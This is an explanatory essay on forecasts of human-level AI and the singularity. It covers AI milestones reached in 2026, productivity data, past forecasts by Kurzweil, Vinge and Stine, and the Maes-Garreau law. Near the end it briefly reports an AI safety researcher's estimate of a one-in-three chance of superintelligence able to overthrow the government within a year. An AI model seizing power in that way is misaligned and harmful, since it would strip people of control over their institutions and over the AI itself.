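A burst like this may be hard to repeat, though. The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859, and the other problems on the list had also accumulated over years or decades. AI systems solved part of that backlog in six months. At the same pace, they would solve the remaining 68 problems in about 13 months, after which the count would have to fall, however good the systems became. Later historians might also count the whole wave as one milestone.

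The results were also uneven. Full solutions to 63% of 372 problems come to about 234, or roughly 6% of the 4,000 the model attempted.

The order of the milestones is harder to reconcile with the 2023 survey than their speed. Researchers had expected machines to wire houses ten years before they solved a famous mathematics problem, but electricians still wire houses. When respondents named a job that would be among the last to be automated, they most often named jobs in the "computer and mathematical" category. If specialists can get the order this wrong, a forecaster can't safely take one ability as a sign that the rest will soon follow.

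### A test that went from under 1% to 100%

The ARC Prize Foundation designs puzzles that are easy for people and hard for current AI. In ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the player must work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. People could solve all of them, while the leading AI models scored below 1%. In November, the foundation verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

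OpenAI's model got that score on a setup adapted to the company's models. On the standard setup, it scored 70.3%. Whether AI had matched people on this test by December 2026 therefore depends on what help the model is allowed.

The rise took eight months, but tests of this kind are likely to produce steep curves. Their designers look for tasks that current models fail, so scores start near zero, and developers then know which weakness to work on. A perfect score also doesn't carry over to ordinary office work, where Hong found the same model inadequate.

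### Physical work and medicine

Progress has been much slower to appear outside mathematics and software. The roboticist Rodney Brooks says a driverless Waymo taxi left him somewhere other than his house, after more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support. He argues that making a machine work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than making it work for the first few dozen customers, and notes that San Francisco has very few driverless taxis compared with its total number of cars. One bad ride is weak evidence about how well the cars drive, but his argument about scale is stronger because a fleet needs vehicles, depots and support staff as well as software.

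In radiology, machines can match humans at one task without matching them at the whole job. The economist Ilian Mihov, quoted in the Chinese business news report *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (Feng, 2026), points out that people once expected AI to make radiologists useless because it can read X-rays and other scans. Hospitals now want more radiologists, since a doctor with AI gets through many more images. Reading scans as well as a doctor and replacing radiologists are therefore different milestones, and reaching the first may have delayed the second.

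The large gains in health are still forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a forecast that life expectancy would rise by ten years, but only in a scenario where AI advances rapidly.

The recent results in mathematics haven't yet led to advances in other fields either. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's 372 results. He expects some of the ideas to become useful once people or AI systems understand them well enough to apply them. The practical milestones would then come later than the proofs.

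### Economic output

Nordhaus expected productivity growth to speed up if machines were replacing workers. The American economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, saw signs of a productivity gain from AI in November 2026 but called them "debatable and not large".

Spending on AI has had a clearer effect. The United States now spends about 2.5% of its GDP a year on data centres and the equipment inside them. Furman used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that the building boom had raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the stock market boom that accompanied it. The effect is small because the country imports most of the equipment. It also does not measure what AI can do, since spending the same amount on building anything else with the same share of imports would have had a similar effect.

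Furman told Feng in July that AI might have added a total of about half a percentage point to productivity since 2019. Productivity grew by 2.1% a year over that period, or about 14% overall, so AI would account for about 1/28 of the growth. Furman expects future growth of about 2.5% a year, up from 1.5%, rather than the 10% some people in Silicon Valley hope for. Output per hour would double in 28 years at 2.5%, compared with a little over seven years at 10%.

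Others doubt that AI has contributed even that much. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) attribute the recent pickup in productivity mostly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the pickup disappears after adjusting for working hours or for how intensively firms were using their capacity.

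These figures are good evidence that the economic milestones had not arrived by 2026, but much weaker evidence about what AI systems could do, because most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Furman guesses that only about a tenth of firms have worked out how to get large gains from it, and he expects the rest to improve even if the models never get better. Output would then rise gradually over many years even if the abilities had all appeared at once.

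### Why "human level" has no single date

Machines can reach human level at even a single ability on several dates, depending on the definition. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, but the 2023 survey roughly estimates that AlphaGo had played a hundred million practice games and Lee 50,000. The survey therefore lists beating the best players after the same amount of practice as a separate milestone. Likewise, an early program beat professional game testers at 47% of Atari games, but only after hundreds of hours of play on games that a person learns in minutes. A forecaster has to say whether "human level" means matching people's results or also matching how quickly they learn.

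The date of human-level AI also depends on how many abilities machines must match. Suppose they will match five human abilities after 1, 4, 9, 20 and 50 years. They will have most of the abilities in year 9 and all of them in year 50, and either year could reasonably be called the date of human-level AI. The expert panel's definition requires 90% of non-physical tasks, while the definition in the AI Impacts surveys requires every task, so their dates would differ even if everyone agreed about the future.

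AI could still bring the dates closer together by speeding up research. If progress on the remaining two abilities became ten times faster in year 9, they would arrive in about years 10 and 13 instead of years 20 and 50. But if the slower one depended on factories or clinical trials and progress on it could only become twice as fast, it would arrive in year 29 or 30, long after the others.

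## How dated forecasts have fared, and what biases them

Forecasters often don't say what would count as success, so anyone scoring an old forecast has to decide. Two of the forecasts already described clearly failed: Henry Adams's calculation that thought would reach its limit in 1921, and the prediction that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Most forecasts about machines are harder to score, and forecasters and their critics have scored the same predictions very differently.

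### Stine's curves and Vinge's window

G. Harry Stine, an American rocket engineer and science fiction writer, made a forecast that clearly failed. In his May 1961 article "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative", he used a curve of vehicle speeds that rose faster than an exponential. The 1997 mailing-list post *STINE* quotes his conclusion that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982", or perhaps sooner. In April 1961, Yuri Gagarin had orbited the Earth at about 27,400 km/h. The record in 1982 was less than 50% higher, at about 39,900 km/h, and the crew of Apollo 10 had set it in 1969.

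Stine's curve covered several technologies, including aeroplanes and rockets, and extending it meant assuming that a faster technology would always replace the last. After the moon landings, nobody had a strong reason to pay for a faster vehicle. Kurzweil makes the same assumption about computing, where by his count it has held for 110 years, across five successive technologies.

Sullivan (1996), in *PREDICTION*, quotes another of Stine's forecasts, that anyone born after 2000 would live for ever, barring accidents. The oldest of those people are now 25, so it is too early to rule this out, but life expectancy would have to rise by at least a year every year. By Kurzweil's figures, it rose from 37 to nearly 80 over two centuries, or about one year every five years. When Damien Broderick (1996) asked Stine about his predictions, Stine didn't retract them and replied only that science fiction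 was still too conservative.

Vinge's 1993 forecast of superhuman intelligence within thirty years failed, because 2023 passed without it. His wider range, 2005 to 2030, has not yet ended. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, mentions only the wider range, which makes Vinge's record look better than it is.

### Kurzweil's marks for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 and marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. The "essentially correct" ones were a few years late, which he allowed because each prediction was for a decade rather than a single year. The first two groups give him a success rate of 86%.

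The researcher Stuart Armstrong got a much lower figure by asking volunteers. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. Nine people marked them on a five-point scale from true to false, each working through the list in a different random order. A separate group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, marked the predictions more harshly. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 assessors, who made 3,078 judgements.

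| Year predicted | Who marked | Items | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 105 | about 24% | about 65% |

Much of the gap in scores for 2009 comes from how generously the marker interprets each prediction. Kurzweil predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. He marked this as correct because people carried phones in their pockets and wore small music players on their sleeves. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* examines his 2005 claim that computers would disappear by 2010. That prediction had already come true when he made it if a smartphone counts as a computer that has disappeared.

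Scores also depend on how predictions are divided into statements. One commenter on Armstrong's results pointed to a prediction that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong counted this as two statements, so Kurzweil lost a mark for the ambitious half and gained one for the trivial half. Related predictions also tend to fail together. All the assessors for 2019 agreed that five statements were false, but all five concerned virtual reality or lifelike contact at a distance, so they were arguably one mistake counted five times.

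Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment". Even 30% is respectable for predictions this specific, though nobody has worked out what a random forecaster would score. Luu (2022), in *futurist predictions*, gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3%, using different rules.

Which predictions failed matters more for convergence than how many did. A commenter who reviewed the 2019 list found that Kurzweil had done best on software, such as speech recognition and translation, and had expected far too much change in hardware and biology. Chips made of carbon nanotubes, for instance, were nowhere near production. Kurzweil had forecast that all these technologies would advance together, but within twenty years some had fallen behind others. Some predictions also came true for unrelated reasons. For example, most teaching and meetings moved online a few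 months after his deadline because of the pandemic.

Some readers suggested that Kurzweil is right about what will happen but wrong about when. If his predictions come true ten years late, the human-level AI he forecast for 2029 should arrive in 2039. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, it should arrive in 2059, sixty years after 1999 instead of thirty. But AI has recently advanced much faster than the technologies that lowered his score, so neither correction is reliable.

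### Where the 2029 forecast stands

Kurzweil has kept the date of 2029 since 1999, but has described what will happen then in at least two ways. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, quote his prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that people questioning it by text won't be able to tell it from a person. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has also repeatedly said that AI will be able to "do everything that any human being can do."

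The first version has arguably come true. In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, questioners mistook OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations when it was told to act like a particular kind of person. Kurzweil's bet on 2029, made with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, requires much longer interviews. The second version had not come true by December 2026. AI systems could prove famous conjectures, but they could not wire a house and still fell short at ordinary office work.

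Orf (2026), in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, writes that experts in 1999 mocked Kurzweil's date for human-level AI because they expected it to take a century or more. Orf also writes that no evidence now points against the date. That is too strong, because AI still lags behind humans at physical work. But Kurzweil deserves credit, since researchers surveyed in 2016 put the same achievement around 2061, and some forecasters now expect it sooner than he does. Under his own scoring rules, he could also claim success if it came a few years late.

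### The Maes-Garreau law

Kevin Kelly, who had argued that the singularity always looks near, proposed in 2007 that people tend to predict favourable technologies will arrive at the latest date they could live to see. He named this the Maes-Garreau law after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces the original evidence for the law to a story Kelly heard from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. In that story, Maes listed everyone she could find who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers. She compared each predicted date with the year the person would turn seventy, and the two matched in every case. But nobody kept the data, and Kelly's own small search showed only that many people expect the singularity within their lifetimes.

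Schmidhuber was open about his own interest. He was born in 1963 and did not expect to live long past 2040. The 80-year lifetime he uses as his unit would take him to 2043. The table gives several forecasters' ages, calculated from their years of birth.

| Forecaster | Born | Forecast made | Age then | Date forecast | Age at that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 1838 | 1909 | 71 | 1921 | 83 |
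| Von Foerster | 1911 | 1960 | 49 | 2026 | 115 |
| Good | 1916 | 1965 | 49 | by 2000 | 84 |
| Solomonoff | 1926 | 1985 | 59 | about 2036 | 110 |
| Stine | 1928 | 1961 | 33 | 1982 | 54 |
| Vinge | 1944 | 1993 | 49 | by 2023 | 79 |
| Kurzweil, human-level AI | 1948 | 1999 | 51 | 2029 | 81 |
| Kurzweil, singularity | 1948 | 2005 | 57 | 2045 | 97 |
| Schmidhuber | 1963 | 2006 | 43 | 2040 | 77 |

Five of the nine dates fall when the forecaster would be between 77 and 84. This is weak support for the law, because the nine are famous cases, not a representative sample. Vinge and Kurzweil were also about fifty and looking thirty years ahead, so their dates would fall when they were about eighty whether or not they were thinking of death.

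Kurzweil's second date for the singularity seems to break the law, because he would be 97 by then. But in an interview that Orf quotes, he said that from the early 2030s medical progress would give people back every year they lose to ageing, so he can still hope to live to see it.

### Armstrong and Sotala's test

Armstrong and his colleague Kaj Sotala tested the law on 257 predictions about AI made since the 1950s, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor gave a range and the year with a 50% chance if the predictor gave probabilities.

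Armstrong and Sotala tested the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people tend to predict a technology will arrive near the end of their own lives. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. An even spread from thirty years before that point to thirty years after would have put about 17% there, so they rejected the law.

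AI Impacts (2015) later reanalyzed the same collection, recording two years for each forecast where it could: the earliest by which the person thought AI more likely than not, and the latest at which the person still thought it unlikely. It did this because "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" may mean different things, and a single median would not show the difference. If the law held exactly, someone ten years older would expect AI ten years sooner, and the correlation between age and waiting time would be close to −1. AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017, which is practically zero.

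Both results concern human-level AI, which wouldn't necessarily save anyone's life. AI Impacts points out that wishful thinking should affect predictions of mind copying or the singularity more strongly, because those could save lives. The law may therefore still describe some of the people who forecast a convergence date, but nobody has tested it properly on them.

Armstrong and Sotala found more support for the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put it 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). A date that far off makes a researcher's work seem relevant, but the prediction can't be proved wrong for most of the researcher's career. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala called the clustering among experts weak evidence, and nearly two-thirds of all the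 predictions fell outside the 16-to-25-year range.

They had a more general reason to distrust experts on this subject. People develop good judgement when they learn quickly whether they were right, as weather forecasters do, and nobody forecasting human-level AI had had that chance. They also separated progress that comes from steady work, which managers can schedule fairly well, from progress that needs a new idea, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody could schedule. Dates calculated from computing power assume that AI needs only steady work, and forecasters seldom argue for that assumption. Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's internal Claude models in November 2026, decades before most AI researchers had expected machines to solve a problem of that kind.

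### Whether agreement among forecasters is evidence

Many forecasters have chosen dates between 2030 and 2050, which would be impressive if they had worked independently. How much agreement is worth depends on how far their errors are related. Suppose n forecasts have errors of the same typical size, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. Their average is then as reliable as the average of

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

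independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty forecasts are worth about 1.9 independent ones, and two hundred are still worth slightly less than two.

The singularity forecasts share sources and assumptions. When Schmidhuber gave his date in 2006, he cited Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil, and he assumed, as Kurzweil did, that computing speeds up a thousandfold per decade. If that rate was too high, the error affected both forecasts. Fisher and Severini argue that disputes about the future of AI mostly reflect different views of the history of technology. People who hold the same view of that history will tend to reach similar dates without adding new information.

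Forecasters also like round numbers. In 1950, Alan Turing chose 2000 for his test. Vinge allowed thirty years. Kurzweil's date of 2029 is thirty years after he published *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and is one of only four years for which he made predictions in the book.

A forecast can keep its date while the predicted event changes. In 2005 Kurzweil expected the machine intelligence created in 2045 to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence. Orf quotes him more recently as saying that people will expand their intelligence a millionfold by 2045. The two statements describe different things, but the second figure is a thousand times smaller, a difference of about ten years at one doubling a year. Schmidhuber gave his Omega point as "between 2030 and 2040" at the start of his 2006 paper and as about 2040 at the end. Armstrong and Sotala complained that it takes careful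 study of that paper to work out what would count as an Omega point.

AI Impacts argues that people who expect AI soon are also overrepresented in published forecasts, because they announce their predictions more often and are more likely to make a career of AI. It estimates that the career effect could shift the experts' dates by decades.

Agreement between forecasts can mean little, since two calculations that use no information about technology gave dates only two years apart. *The Meta-LW Doomsday Argument* (2025), which is deliberately silly, takes the rule that anything observed at a random moment will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far, and applies it to people's interest in the rule itself. The website LessWrong was 16 years old in 2025, so mentions of the rule there should stop around 2041. Alexey Turchin, who studies global risks, had made a similar calculation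 in 2018, starting from 1993, and got 2043. He noted that many predictions of the singularity and the end of the world give dates around 2030 to 2050.

### How dates moved in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, several forecasts moved to much earlier dates. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) wrote in November that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away. He now expects AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027.

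He mainly argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI already does well. Solving a long list of well-defined problems doesn't give mathematicians the new theories they most want, but AI companies mainly want methods that work, and they have made great progress without much new theory. He also cites evidence that the process has begun, including Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

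The comparison is imperfect because a computer can check a proof with little computation, while testing a new training method may need a large and expensive experiment, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a big one. Still, Patel's change of mind is stronger evidence than another early date from someone who always gave early dates. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) recalls that he had spent a year and a half arguing that the models' poor ability to learn limited their usefulness.

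Dwarkesh Patel's forecast isn't independent of the others. Like other forecasters, he relies on METR's study of Anthropic, and he thanks Thomas Larsen, who worked on *AI 2027*, for working with him on the essay. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. These people read the same reports and talk to each other, so their dates are likely to move together.

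Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has seen the same results but expects progress to take longer. In the discussion *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil doubts that AI systems could keep improving themselves through many rounds with a fixed supply of computing power and little new data. His median date for full automation is 2040, which is not directly comparable with Patel's 2030 because machines could surpass experts in every field years before they took over all the work.

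The subtitle of economist John Quiggin's *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026) puts superhuman AI 20 years away, "like fusion power". Taken literally, the joke gives 2046, one year after Kurzweil's date. Most of the article is Quiggin's 2005 review of Kurzweil's book. In it, he observed that computing had advanced rapidly while much else had hardly changed. For example, his copy of the book had taken six weeks to arrive from America, about as long as a book would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship. This is a good objection to convergence across all technologies, but an argument from 2005 can't show that the AI results of 2026 will lead nowhere.

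Quiggin's newer argument, in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), is about spending on computing. If computing becomes a thousand times cheaper, total spending on it stays the same when the elasticity of demand is 1, because purchases grow exactly as fast as prices fall. Spending rises fourfold at an elasticity of 1.2 and falls to a quarter at 0.8. Quiggin says the elasticity has been close to 1 for decades, which kept computing's share of the economy roughly constant. He thinks it slightly more plausible that AI will transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, than that it will take over the economy, but "no one can tell for sure". His argument is a reason to expect the economic effects to come late. It is much weaker evidence about when machines will surpass people, and Nordhaus's tests are a better way to follow that.

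The newly shortened forecasts all depart from the habit of predicting that AI is about twenty years away. They may be wrong in some other way, but they can be checked sooner. Kokotajlo considers it slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate their research in 2027. Erdil expects that by then AI systems can beat any game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
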